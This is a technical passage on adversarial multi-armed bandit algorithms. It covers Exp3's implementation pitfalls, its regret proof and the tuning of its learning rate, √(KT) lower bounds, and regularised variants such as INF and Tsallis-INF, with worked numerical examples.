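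The total weight shrinks by at most a fraction η per round, so the expected number of attempts is at most e², about 7.4, if T is at least 2K ln K. In the running example, the same calculation gives at most 1.02. Both methods draw arms with exactly the right probabilities, so the regret bound is unchanged.

The bins require weights that never grow, so they do not carry over directly to the 2002 reward version, but the tree does if the program draws an arm uniformly with probability γ and uses the tree otherwise. A learning rate that falls during the game complicates both methods because each reduction changes every weight. Sato and Ito lower it only once every K rounds, which adds K√(ln K) to the bound, about 15 for ten arms.

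Special structure can also reduce the time per round when there are very many arms. In *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), the arms are the cells of a d-dimensional grid with 1/μ cells along each side. The paper's version of Exp3 takes time of order d logᵈ(1/μ) + d³ per round, although the grid has (1/μ)ᵈ cells.

### Common errors and their symptoms

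Exp3 uses two sets of probabilities that are easy to confuse. Blum's *The Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problem* distinguishes them by presenting Exp3 as a wrapper around a full-information algorithm. The inner algorithm computes each arm's share of the total weight, and the wrapper mixes that share with the uniform distribution. The reward estimate must divide by the mixed probability.

If γ is 0.01 and nine of the ten arms have shares of 0.0001 each, the player draws each of those nine with probability 0.0011, so dividing by the share makes their estimates about 11 times too large on average. A symptom of this mistake is that poor arms keep regaining large shares. A simple test is to average one divided by the recorded probability of the drawn arm over all the rounds. Since Σᵢ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = K, the result should be close to 10 over a full game, whereas dividing by the shares in this example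 would give about 100.

Another mistake is to update the arms that the player did not draw, for example by replacing their estimate of 0 with a neutral 0.5. This adds 0.5 × (1 − pᵢ) to the average estimate of arm i, a bonus that is largest for the arms the player seldom draws. With two arms that always give rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the average estimates become equal when the better arm has probability 0.9, and the probabilities stick there. The player keeps choosing the worse arm one time in ten and loses about 4,000 in reward over 100,000 rounds. When one arm is plainly better, probabilities that stall well short of their limit are a sign of this kind of error.

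Rewards outside the assumed range make the weights jump suddenly. A reward of 5 from an arm at the minimum probability multiplies its weight by e⁵, about 148, when the factor should be at most e. Recording the largest exponent used in step 5 can reveal this error, since the exponent should never exceed 1. If the program uses delays as rewards, the player will settle on the slowest route.

Running Exp3 on a reward table with a known answer catches most of these mistakes. For example, if one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the other nine always give 0, and γ is 0.01, the good arm's probability should be about 0.93 by round 5,000.

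## Setting the learning rate and reading the guarantee

Exp3's only parameter, γ, sets both how often the player explores blindly and how strongly the weights respond to each reward. Auer and colleagues proved a regret bound for every value of γ, and the best choice of γ follows from it. Write G_max for the total reward of the best arm and G for the player's total. For any γ above 0 and at most 1, any reward table and any number of rounds,

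G_max − E[G] ≤ (e − 1)γ G_max + (K ln K)/γ.

With ten arms, 100,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is at most 1,718 + 2,303 = 4,021.

### The proof

The proof follows a single number through the game, the sum of the weights W(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t). This sum can grow quickly only if the player collects a lot of reward. It is also at least as large as the weight of any one arm, which reflects that arm's estimated total. Together these two facts mean that the player must earn nearly as much as the arm's estimates add up to. (If γ = 1 the bound exceeds G_max and there is nothing to prove, so take γ below 1.)

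Start with one round. The update multiplies each weight by exp(γx̂ᵢ/K), so

W(t + 1)/W(t) = Σᵢ (wᵢ/W(t)) · exp(γ x̂ᵢ/K).

The uniform share keeps every exponent at or below 1, which permits the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x². The rule for the probabilities also implies that wᵢ/W(t) is at most pᵢ/(1 − γ). Substituting both gives

W(t + 1)/W(t) ≤ 1 + [(γ/K)/(1 − γ)] Σᵢ pᵢx̂ᵢ + [(e − 2)(γ/K)²/(1 − γ)] Σᵢ pᵢx̂ᵢ².

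Each sum reduces to a single term because only the drawn arm has a nonzero estimate. In Σᵢ pᵢx̂ᵢ, the probability cancels, leaving the reward the player received. In Σᵢ pᵢx̂ᵢ², one factor of the probability cancels, leaving the reward times the estimate, which is at most the estimate. In the worked example with three arms and γ = 0.3, the sum of the weights grew from 3 to 3.271 in round 1, a factor of 1.090, which is below the inequality's upper bound of 1.139.

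Now take logarithms, use ln(1 + x) ≤ x, and add up all T rounds. The left-hand sides telescope:

ln(W(T + 1)/W(1)) ≤ [(γ/K)/(1 − γ)] G + [(e − 2)(γ/K)²/(1 − γ)] Σₜ Σᵢ x̂ᵢ(t).

For the lower bound, pick any arm j. Its final weight is exp((γ/K) Σₜ x̂ⱼ(t)), and the weights start with a sum of K, so

ln(W(T + 1)/W(1)) ≥ (γ/K) Σₜ x̂ⱼ(t) − ln K.

Putting the two together and multiplying through by (1 − γ)K/γ yields

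G ≥ (1 − γ) Σₜ x̂ⱼ(t) − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)(γ/K) Σₜ Σᵢ x̂ᵢ(t).

This holds on every run, however the draws come out, but it compares the player's reward with estimates. Taking expectations replaces each estimate with the true reward, because the estimates are unbiased. The double sum becomes the total reward of all K arms, which is at most K · G_max. If j is the best arm, then

E[G] ≥ (1 − γ)G_max − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)γ G_max,

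and rearranging gives the theorem.

The argument uses no probability distribution for the rewards, but it requires them to lie between 0 and 1, both to cap the exponent and to simplify the squared term. The uniform share is needed only to cap the exponent. The reward estimates are unbiased only if the adversary sets each round's rewards without seeing that round's draw. The last step also requires an oblivious adversary, because it treats the best arm as fixed. Against an adaptive adversary, the same steps work only for an arm chosen in advance, so they bound the pseudo-regret.

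The proof shows where the terms of the bound come from. The player loses up to γG_max by drawing uniformly in a fraction γ of the rounds, and up to (e − 2)γG_max through the noise in the estimates. The remaining (K ln K)/γ arises because the player starts with equal weights and has to learn which arm should get more weight.

### Choosing γ

An expression of the form aγ + b/γ is smallest when its two terms are equal, at γ = √(b/a), where it comes to 2√(ab). The player does not know G_max, but it cannot exceed T. Using T in its place gives

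γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)) and regret ≤ 2√(e − 1) · √(TK ln K),

provided this γ is at most 1. For ten arms and 100,000 rounds, γ is about 0.0116 and the bound is about 3,980, or 0.04 per round. The earlier figure of about 1,500 left out the constant 2√(e − 1), which is about 2.62.

The table below shows how the bound changes when γ is set wrongly. The last column gives a rough calculation of the actual expected regret in one easy case, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine always give 0.

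| γ | (e − 1)γT | (K ln K)/γ | Bound | Regret on the easy table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00116 (ten times too small) | 199 | 19,891 | 20,090 | about 20,000 |
| 0.0058 (half) | 995 | 3,978 | 4,973 | about 4,500 |
| 0.0116 | 1,989 | 1,989 | 3,978 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0232 (double) | 3,978 | 995 | 4,973 | about 3,100 |
| 0.116 (ten times too large) | 19,891 | 199 | 20,090 | about 10,600 |

Setting γ wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only a quarter, but a factor of ten makes it five times as large. If γ is ten times too large, the player draws uniformly in about 11,600 rounds and picks one of the nine bad arms in most of them. If it is ten times too small, the weights change so slowly that an arm needs an estimated lead of about 8,600 before its weight is even 2.7 times that of another.

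The last column also suggests that the bound is not very loose for this algorithm. On the easy table, the logarithm of the good arm's weight grows by γ/K per round on average. The probability that the other nine arms still hold, summed over the rounds, is almost exactly (K ln K)/γ, and the uniform draws add about 0.9γT.

Auer and colleagues allow any upper bound g on G_max in place of T, so a player who knows that no arm can earn much should use a g smaller than T. Suppose the arms are advertisements, a click is worth 1, and no advertisement attracts clicks from more than 2% of the 100,000 visitors. Then g is 2,000, γ rises from 0.0116 to about 0.082, and the regret bound falls to about 560. Keeping γ at 0.0116 would give a bound of about 2,030, which is more than the best advertisement could earn in the whole game.

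### The version with losses

Using losses instead of rewards and dropping the uniform share nearly halves the regret bound. Let ℓᵢ(t) be the loss of arm i in round t and ℓ̂ᵢ(t) its importance-weighted estimate. The player draws arm i with probability proportional to exp(−ηL̂ᵢ), where η is the learning rate and L̂ᵢ is the sum of the arm's estimated losses so far. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Gilles Stoltz with noticing, in 2005, that Exp3 does not need the uniform share.

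The proof has the same shape. The inequality it uses, e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, needs no cap on the estimates, and it gives

W(t + 1)/W(t) ≤ 1 − η Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ².

The sum Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ is the loss that the player actually suffered. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and comparing with the final weight of arm j, exactly as before, gives

player's total loss − Σₜ ℓ̂ⱼ(t) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ(t)ℓ̂ᵢ(t)².

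As with the reward estimates, weighting the squares by the probabilities keeps their expected sum at or below K in each round. The double sum is therefore at most KT in expectation, and

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The two terms are equal at η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), which gives the bound √(2KT ln K). In the running case η is about 0.00215 and the bound about 2,146, or 0.021 per round. Neu's *Easiness in Bandits* gives a two-line version of this calculation. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a rate smaller by a factor of √2, which by the formula above raises the bound by 6%, to about 2,276.

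If we write η as γ/K, the terms that grow with the learning rate add up to 1.72γT in the proof for the reward version and 0.5γT in this one. Dropping the uniform share accounts for γT of the difference, and the tighter inequality accounts for the rest. On the easy table, the same kind of rough calculation gives a regret of about 1,100 instead of 3,000.

In the loss version, a player can return to a neglected good arm without exploring on purpose, whereas the reward version relies on the uniform share for this. Suppose the leading arm has almost all the probability, the other nine have one in a million each, and the leader then starts giving a reward of 0 while the others give 1. In the loss version, the leader's estimated loss grows by about 1 per round, so the others gain on it even though the player isn't drawing them, and they catch up after about 6,400 rounds. In the reward version without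 a uniform share, a reward of 0 changes no weight, so the probabilities would stay the same until the player drew one of the other arms by chance. That would take about 111,000 rounds on average, which is longer than the game.

The guarantee applies to the average over the player's random draws. *Explore no more* (2015) points out that the loss estimates fluctuate too much to give a similar bound for a single run, so such a bound needs a different estimate.

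### When the player does not know the horizon

Both tuned values depend on T, and a website's owner rarely knows how many visitors it will get. A rough guess is often good enough. Since η depends on the square root of T, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four makes η wrong by a factor of two, which raises the bound by a quarter. If the player tunes η for 100,000 rounds and the game lasts a million, the bound is about 11,800, compared with about 6,800 for the right rate. But with a fixed η the bound keeps growing in proportion to T, so no single value works for games of every length.

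The oldest remedy is the doubling trick, which *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces to the 1995 paper on the rigged casino. The player divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and starts a fresh copy of Exp3 in each, tuned to that block's length. No single arm can do better over the whole game than the best arm of each block chosen separately, so the regret is at most the sum of the blocks' bounds. These bounds grow by a factor of √2 from one block to the next, so their sum is at most 2 + √2, about 3.41, times the bound for a known horizon. Sato and Ito give the result for the loss version as 4.83√(KT ln K), which is about 7,330 in the running example. That game of 100,000 rounds ends in the seventeenth block, and the seventeen bounds add up to about 5,900.

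Changing how fast the blocks grow does not help much. Besson and Kaufmann found that the best growth factor is about 2.62 instead of 2, which only reduces the multiplier from 3.41 to 3.33. Blocks of equal length are much worse, because the total bound then grows in proportion to T. With a restart every 1,000 rounds, each block has a bound of about 215, so a hundred blocks have a total bound of about 21,500.

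Restarting also discards everything the player has learned. This multiplies regret by only a constant factor when regret grows like √T, but by more when it grows like ln T, as it can in a stochastic bandit. The player then incurs logarithmic regret in each of about log₂ T blocks, and Besson and Kaufmann proved that doubling raises the total from ln T to at least the order of (ln T)². Horizons that grow much faster, for example by repeated squaring, preserve a ln T bound up to a constant factor, but nobody has shown that they also preserve a √T bound. In simulations of stochastic algorithms, a variant that updated the horizon without discarding data did better than restarting, but Besson and Kaufmann left its analysis open.

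Auer and colleagues' own algorithm for an unknown horizon, Exp3.1, uses a guess of the best arm's total reward instead of T. The guess g starts at (K ln K)/(e − 1), which is 13.4 for ten arms, and quadruples at every restart, so γ starts at 1 and halves each time. The player resets the weights at a restart but keeps adding to each arm's estimated total. When the largest of these totals rises above g − K/γ, the player moves to the next guess. No single estimate can exceed K/γ, so this margin prevents any total from passing g before the player notices. If the best arm earned all 100,000, the game would typically end on the eighth guess, with g about 220,000 and γ = 1/128.

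The regret of Exp3.1 is at most

10.5√(G_max K ln K) + 13.8K + 2K ln K,

for every T. If G_max is 100,000, this is about 16,100, four times the bound for a known horizon. In return, the bound depends on what the best arm earns and not on how long the game lasts. In a game of ten million rounds whose best arm earns only 10,000, it is about 5,200, whereas Exp3 tuned to ten million rounds has a bound of about 19,900, which says nothing. As Neu remarks, this kind of bound is useful only if the best arm is bad. (Bounds that are small when the best arm has little loss are harder to get, and come later.) In a game of 100,000 rounds, it has no advantage for a player who knows T. Wherever Exp3.1's bound is below G_max, the bound for plain Exp3 with γ = 0.0116 is lower still.

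A learning rate that shrinks over time avoids restarts altogether. In the loss version, the player uses

η(t) = √(ln K/(Kt))

in round t. For ten arms it falls from 0.48 in round 1 to 0.015 in round 1,000 and 0.0015 in round 100,000. The earlier proof no longer works as it stands, because consecutive sums of weights now use different rates and their logarithms do not telescope. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi track a related quantity instead,

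Φ(η) = (1/η) ln[(1/K) Σᵢ exp(−ηL̂ᵢ)].

Its derivative in η is a Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by η², so it is never negative. Lowering the rate can therefore only lower Φ, and the leftover terms reduce the bound on regret. For any rate that never increases, they get

pseudo-regret ≤ (ln K)/η(T) + (K/2) Σₜ η(t).

Because 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, each of the two terms is at most √(KT ln K). Together they give a bound of 2√(KT ln K), which holds for every T simultaneously. In the running example, the bound is about 960 at round 10,000 and about 3,035 for the full game.

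A fixed-rate program multiplies the drawn arm's weight by exp(−η × estimate) and stores the result. Sato and Ito warn that it is an easy mistake to replace η with η(t) in that line. Each estimate then keeps the rate from its own round, so an estimated loss from round 100 would count about 32 times as much as an equal one from round 100,000. The program must instead store each arm's estimated total loss and recompute all the weights from these totals at the current rate, either every round or at least once every K rounds.

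| Method | Bound | K = 10, T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, known horizon | 2.62√(KT ln K) | 3,980 |
| Losses, known horizon | 1.41√(KT ln K) | 2,146 |
| Losses, shrinking rate | 2√(KT ln K) | 3,035 |
| Losses, rate lowered every K rounds | 2√(KT ln K) + K√(ln K) | 3,050 |
| Losses, doubling with restarts | 4.83√(KT ln K) | 7,330 |
| Exp3.1 | 10.5√(G_max K ln K) + 13.8K + 2K ln K | up to 16,100 |

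These are upper bounds, so their order does not prove which method does best on a particular table. Still, the shrinking rate has the smallest bound for an unknown horizon, keeps all its data and takes one extra line of code. It is the sensible default unless the player has a good estimate of T. (Other algorithms remove the factor √(ln K) from the bound.)

### Reading the number

The bound of 2,146 holds for every possible table, including those an adversary designs with full knowledge of the algorithm. On most tables the regret will be lower. For example, it is zero if all ten arms give equal rewards in each round.

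The guarantee is also weak when no fixed arm earns much, because it is measured against the best fixed arm. Suppose each of the ten arms pays 1 during its own tenth of the game and 0 otherwise. Every fixed arm then earns 10,000, so the player's guaranteed expected total is at least 7,854. A player who draws arms uniformly expects 10,000, and one who always switched to the paying arm in time would earn 100,000. For rewards that drift like this, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi consider a comparison with sequences that switch arms more relevant.

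In short games the bound can exceed the total reward available. The bound, √(2KT ln K), is larger than T whenever T is below 2K ln K, and Sato and Ito call running Exp3 in that range almost meaningless. With ten arms, this affects only games of up to 46 rounds, or about 158 rounds under the reward version's bound, which has a larger constant. With 10,000 arms, 2K ln K is about 184,000, so the bound is uninformative even for a 100,000-round game.

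Even above that threshold, guaranteeing a small average loss can take many rounds. The bound falls to ε per round after 2K(ln K)/ε² rounds. With ten arms, that is about 18,000 rounds for ε = 0.05 and about 460,000 for ε = 0.01.

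## How small the regret can be made: the square root of KT

Exp3's best guarantee in the running case is about 2,146. No algorithm can guarantee less than 50, and the rewards that prove this are ordinary coin flips. Auer and colleagues showed that for any K of at least 2, any T and any player, some reward table makes the expected regret at least

(1/20) · min{√(KT), T}.

Exp3's guarantee is larger than the lower bound by a constant factor and a factor of √(ln K). In 2002 nobody knew whether a better algorithm could remove the √(ln K) or a better proof could add it to the lower bound. *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) gave an algorithm whose regret is of order √(KT), so the lower bound already had the right order.

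### One slightly loaded coin

Before play begins, the adversary picks one arm at random and makes it give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise. Every other arm gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each reward is drawn independently of the other draws and of the player's choices.

The proof sets ε to ¼√(K/T), which is 0.0025 for ten arms and 100,000 rounds. The loaded arm then earns 50,250 on average and each of the others 50,000, so a player who never tried the loaded arm would earn 250 less on average than one who always chose it.

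To find that arm, the player needs evidence, and relative entropy measures how much evidence there is. Suppose the data really come from a distribution P, and a rival distribution Q might also explain them. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely P makes the data than Q does:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and it adds up over successive tosses. If P is a fair coin and Q is the loaded one, a single toss gives

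−½ ln(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε²,

which is 0.0000125 here. Ten thousand tosses give 0.125. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a statement about probabilities: the chance of any event under P differs from its chance under Q by at most √(KL/2). After 10,000 tosses that limit is 0.25, so no test can reliably tell the two coins apart.

Suppose first that all ten coins are fair. The player divides 100,000 plays among ten arms, so at least one arm is played 10,000 times or fewer on average. Suppose this is arm 7, and that its coin is now loaded. The player can notice the change only by playing arm 7, and 10,000 plays provide at most 0.125 of evidence. Loading the coin therefore changes the probability of anything the player might do by at most 0.25. The average number of plays of arm 7 can rise by at most 0.25 × 100,000 = 25,000, to 35,000. In the remaining rounds, which number at least 65,000 on average,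 the player tosses a fair coin and loses an average of 0.0025 per round, for a total of at least about 162.

The square root comes from the choice of ε. A player who never finds the loaded arm has regret εT, and T/K plays give about 2ε²T/K of evidence. Setting ε to a constant times √(K/T) keeps the evidence at a fixed level and makes that regret a constant times √(KT). A much larger ε would let the player find the loaded arm, and a much smaller one would make missing it add little regret.

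### The bound for every player

In the argument above, the adversary loads the arm that a particular player neglects. Auer and colleagues load a random arm instead, so that one distribution of tables works against every player. Let Nᵢ be the number of plays of arm i, E₀ the average when all coins are fair and Eᵢ the average when arm i is the loaded one. The reasoning about arm 7 gives, for every i,

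Eᵢ[Nᵢ] ≤ E₀[Nᵢ] + (T/2) √(−E₀[Nᵢ] ln(1 − 4ε²)).

The values of E₀[Nᵢ] add up to T, so their square roots add up to at most √(KT). Averaging over the K arms gives

expected regret ≥ ε (T − T/K − (T/2) √(−(T/K) ln(1 − 4ε²))).

Setting ε to ¼ · min{√(K/T), 1} and simplifying gives the constant 1/20. The constant is small because it must hold for two arms as well as ten. With ten arms and ε = 0.0045, the unsimplified formula gives a lower bound of about 202 instead of 50.

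Randomising does not help the player here. A player who draws arms at random could make all the random draws before the first round and then follow the resulting deterministic plan. The coin tosses don't depend on the player's choices, so the bound holds for each plan and therefore for any mixture of plans. If the average regret over all tables is at least 202, at least one fixed table of zeros and ones gives the player at least that much regret. An oblivious adversary who knows the algorithm can write that table down in advance instead of tossing coins during play.

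With ten arms that are all fair coins, luck alone causes an expected regret of about 240, a slightly better lower bound than the loaded coin gives. But this bound grows only like √(T ln K). With 1,000 arms it is about 510, whereas the loaded coin gives about 2,490.

The difference matters because Hedge achieves regret of order √(T ln K) when the player sees every reward. Auer and colleagues point out that their bound rules out any bandit guarantee that grows as a power of ln K times a power of T with exponent below one. With 10,000 arms and 100,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 1,370, while a player with bandit feedback cannot guarantee less than about 7,700.

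The lower bound also applies to stochastic bandits, since the hard case behind it is itself a stochastic bandit. Audibert and Bubeck found a deterministic rule, MOSS, whose regret on any independent rewards is at most 49√(KT), which is within a constant factor of the lower bound. They report that careful tuning reduces the constant to 5.7. MOSS is a version of UCB whose exploration bonus vanishes once the player has tried an arm T/K times, which is 10,000 in the running example. So the worst-case regret with independent coins is the same, up to a constant factor, as against an adversary who can choose any table of rewards.

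The hard case does depend on there being a single good arm. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, studied stochastic bandits in which A of the K arms are equally good and better than the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest worst-case regret is

((K − A)/√(KA)) · √T.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 900 for ten arms if one of them is best, 224 if five are tied for best and 33 if nine are. The player gets these rates by picking a random subset of the arms and running an ordinary bandit algorithm on it. To do this, the player needs a fairly accurate estimate of A. Ji and colleagues proved that a player who does nearly as well as possible for one value of A must do clearly worse than the best possible for much smaller values.

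### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Removing the logarithm takes a wider family of algorithms, of which Exp3 is one member. Follow-the-regularised-leader modifies follow-the-leader by adding a term that resists putting all the probability on one arm. In each round the player chooses the probabilities p₁, …, p_K that minimise

Σᵢ pᵢL̂ᵢ + R(p)/η,

where L̂ᵢ is the estimated total loss of arm i and η is the learning rate. The function R is the regulariser. It is smallest when the probabilities are equal and grows as they concentrate, so a small η keeps them close to uniform for longer.

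Exponential weights result from choosing the negative entropy,

R(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which runs from −ln K for equal probabilities to 0 when one arm has them all. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one arm to another must not change the total. This requires L̂ᵢ + (1 + ln pᵢ)/η to be the same for every arm, and solving for pᵢ gives probabilities proportional to exp(−ηL̂ᵢ). That is the loss version of Exp3.

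The regret bound for any member of this family has two parts. The *penalty* is the range of the regulariser divided by η, and it reflects how far the player starts from the best arm. The *stability* term accounts for the regret added in each round by reacting to noisy estimates. For the entropy, the penalty is (ln K)/η and the stability term is ηK/2 per round, as in the previous section. Over T rounds the bound is therefore (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, which is smallest when η makes the two parts equal, giving √(2KT ln K).

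So the logarithm enters through the penalty, as the range of the entropy. A regulariser with a smaller range would not be enough, because the stability term could grow in return. But some of the entropy's stability term is wasted on unlikely arms. When an arm's loss is 1, it contributes its probability times its average squared estimate, pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1, so an arm with a probability of one in a million adds as much to the bound as the leader does.

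The solution is a regulariser that makes small probabilities harder to move. *Online Learning* (2019) gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, as the only reason for choosing the one used below. The entropy has second derivative 1/p, while −4√p has second derivative 1/p^(3/2), which is much larger when p is small. If the player draws an arm of probability p and incurs a loss of 1, then for small enough η, the update before renormalising lowers that arm's probability by about η with the entropy, but by only about η√p with −4√p.

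This protection costs a wider range, so it pays only when there are enough arms.

| | Range of the regulariser | Stability term per round, divided by η | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 10 arms | 2.30 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Square root, 10 arms | 8.65 | 1.58 | 13.7 |
| Entropy, 1,000 arms | 6.91 | 500 | 3,454 |
| Square root, 1,000 arms | 122 | 15.8 | 1,937 |

The product is ½K ln K for the entropy and always below 2K for the square root. The logarithm is also present in Exp3's actual regret, not just in the proven bound, and no choice of learning rate removes it.

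### INF: choosing the probabilities first

Audibert and Bubeck did not start from a regulariser. They asked which functions could replace the exponential, and set

pᵢ = ψ(Ĝᵢ − C),

where Ĝᵢ is the estimated total reward of arm i, ψ is an increasing function and C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. When ψ is an exponential, C has a simple formula that amounts to dividing by the sum of the weights, and the algorithm is Exp3. For most other functions the player has to find C numerically. This is why they called the algorithm the Implicitly Normalized Forecaster, or INF. The search is easy, because C lies a little above the largest estimated total and the sum of the probabilities falls steadily as C rises.

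They chose a power of −1/x for ψ, sometimes adding a small constant to keep the probabilities away from zero. A power shrinks the probabilities of arms that fall behind more slowly than an exponential, which reduces them almost to zero.

The proof expresses the player's total reward through the inverse of ψ. The round-to-round changes in the probabilities then nearly add up to an integral that depends only on the first and last probabilities. The hard part is bounding the remaining error, because this requires showing that a single update changes the relevant quantities by at most a constant factor.

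The resulting upper bound is 100√(KT) for the third power and 15√(KT) for the power 1.5. In the running case, the first bound is 100,000, which equals the number of rounds, and the second is 15,000, seven times Exp3's bound. 15√(KT) is smaller than Exp3's √(2KT ln K) only if there are more than 10⁴⁸ arms. INF settled the order of the minimax regret, but its guarantee gave no reason to switch from Exp3 for any realistic number of arms.

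*Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) extended the analysis to other kinds of feedback. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (Abernethy, Lee and Tewari, 2015) later obtained the √(KT) order by regularising with the Tsallis entropy, a family of functions that includes the ordinary entropy as a limiting case.

### Tsallis-INF

The Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, replaces the logarithm in the ordinary entropy with a power α. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use α = 1/2. Up to terms that make no difference to the choice of probabilities, their regulariser is

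R(p) = −4 Σᵢ √pᵢ.

Minimising Σᵢ pᵢL̂ᵢ + R(p)/η gives the sampling formula

pᵢ = 4 / (η(L̂ᵢ − x))²,

where x is a number below all the estimated losses that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is INF with the second power, written for losses. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in the loss version of Exp3.

The only new step is finding x. Zimmert and Seldin use Newton's method, which repeats the update

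x ← x − (Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) / (η Σᵢ pᵢ^(3/2))

until the probabilities add up to one. Starting from the previous round's x, this takes only a few repetitions.

If three arms have estimated losses of 0, 2 and 10, and η is 1, the formula gives 1, 0.25 and 0.028 at the starting value x = −2. These add up to 1.278. The first update moves x to −2.246, where the sum is 1.042. The second moves it to −2.297 and the third to −2.299, where the sum is 1 to four decimal places. The resulting probabilities are 0.757, 0.216 and 0.026. Exponential weights with the same η give 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004, so Tsallis-INF is about 660 times as likely to choose the third arm.

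The comparison is fairer when each rule uses the learning rate that suits it. In the running example, these rates are 0.00215 for Exp3 and 0.00894 for Tsallis-INF, as derived below. In the table, one arm has the lowest estimated loss, and the estimated losses of the other nine are all higher by the same amount.

| Leader's advantage | Exp3: leader | Exp3: each other arm | Tsallis-INF: leader | Tsallis-INF: each other arm |
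|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.487 | 0.057 | 0.718 | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00002 | 0.984 | 0.0018 |

Tsallis-INF moves towards the leading arm sooner than Exp3 does, but it continues to draw the other arms more often. When the leader is ahead by 5,000, Tsallis-INF draws a given trailing arm about once in 550 rounds, and Exp3 about once in 46,000. This is because the probability of drawing a trailing arm falls with the square of its distance from the leader in Tsallis-INF, but exponentially in Exp3.

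### A proof without the logarithm

With a fixed learning rate, the proof for Tsallis-INF fits in a few lines. It uses the same split into penalty and stability as Zimmert and Seldin's. The proof for Exp3 followed the sum of the weights through the game. This one follows the smallest value that the player's objective can take:

F(L) = min over p of [Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ − (4/η) Σᵢ √pᵢ].

(With the entropy in place of the square roots, F would be −1/η times the logarithm of the sum of the weights, so the two proofs track the same kind of quantity.)

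At the start, all the estimated losses are 0, so the best p is uniform and F equals −4√K/η. At the end, F is at most L̂ⱼ − 4/η for any arm j, because that is the value obtained by putting all the probability on j. F therefore rises by at most L̂ⱼ + 4(√K − 1)/η over the whole game.

*One round.* Since the probabilities add up to one, subtracting x from every Lᵢ and adding x back at the end leaves F unchanged:

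F(L) = x + min over p of Σᵢ [pᵢ(Lᵢ − x) − (4/η)√pᵢ].

If we drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, the minimum cannot rise, and we can minimise over each arm separately. For an arm with Lᵢ − x = a, the smallest value is −4/(η²a), reached at pᵢ = 4/(ηa)², which is the sampling formula. For the current losses and the x the algorithm has found, these probabilities do add up to one, so dropping the requirement does not change the minimum.

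Suppose the player now draws arm i and suffers loss ℓ. Only Lᵢ changes, by ℓ/pᵢ. If we keep the old x, the separate problems still give a lower bound on the new F, and the increase in F is at least

4/(η²a) − 4/(η²(a + ℓ/pᵢ)) = ℓ / (1 + ηℓ/(2√pᵢ)),

where the equality uses a = 2/(η√pᵢ). Because 1/(1 + z) ≥ 1 − z and ℓ ≤ 1, this is at least ℓ − η/(2√pᵢ). In other words, the player's loss in the round is at most the rise in F plus η/(2√pᵢ).

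*The average over the draw.* The player draws arm i with probability pᵢ, so the extra term averages

Σᵢ pᵢ · η/(2√pᵢ) = (η/2) Σᵢ √pᵢ ≤ (η/2)√K.

At this step, the analysis of Exp3 has the term ηK/2. The sum of the square roots reaches √K only when all arms are equally likely, and it shrinks as the player settles on one arm. In the last row of the table above it is about 1.38, compared with 3.16 at the start.

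*Adding up.* Summing over the rounds and taking expectations replaces L̂ⱼ with the true loss of arm j, so

pseudo-regret ≤ 4(√K − 1)/η + (η/2)√K · T.

With η = √(8/T), this comes to

√(8KT) − √(2T).

The regret bound has a leading constant of √8, about 2.83, and no logarithmic factor. The learning rate η doesn't depend on the number of arms. In the running example, η is 0.00894 and the bound is 2,381.

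As in the proof for Exp3, arm j has to be fixed in advance, so against an adaptive adversary the bound covers only pseudo-regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conjectured that the logarithm cannot be avoided in expected regret against adaptive adversaries. For realised regret it does return, as *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) shows with a lower bound of order √(KT ln K) that holds with constant probability. (The next section takes up guarantees for single runs.)

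### Halving the constant

Zimmert and Lattimore (2019), in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, reduced the leading constant to √2 for a known horizon. The improvement comes from less noisy estimates. The player subtracts 1/2 from the loss before dividing by the probability, and adds 1/2 back afterwards:

ℓ̂ᵢ = (ℓᵢ − 1/2)/pᵢ + 1/2 for the drawn arm, and 1/2 for every other arm.

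Using 1/2 as the estimate for undrawn arms would by itself bias the result, but the correction to the drawn arm cancels this bias. Averaged over the draw, the estimate for arm i is (ℓᵢ − 1/2) + pᵢ/2 + (1 − pᵢ)/2 = ℓᵢ.

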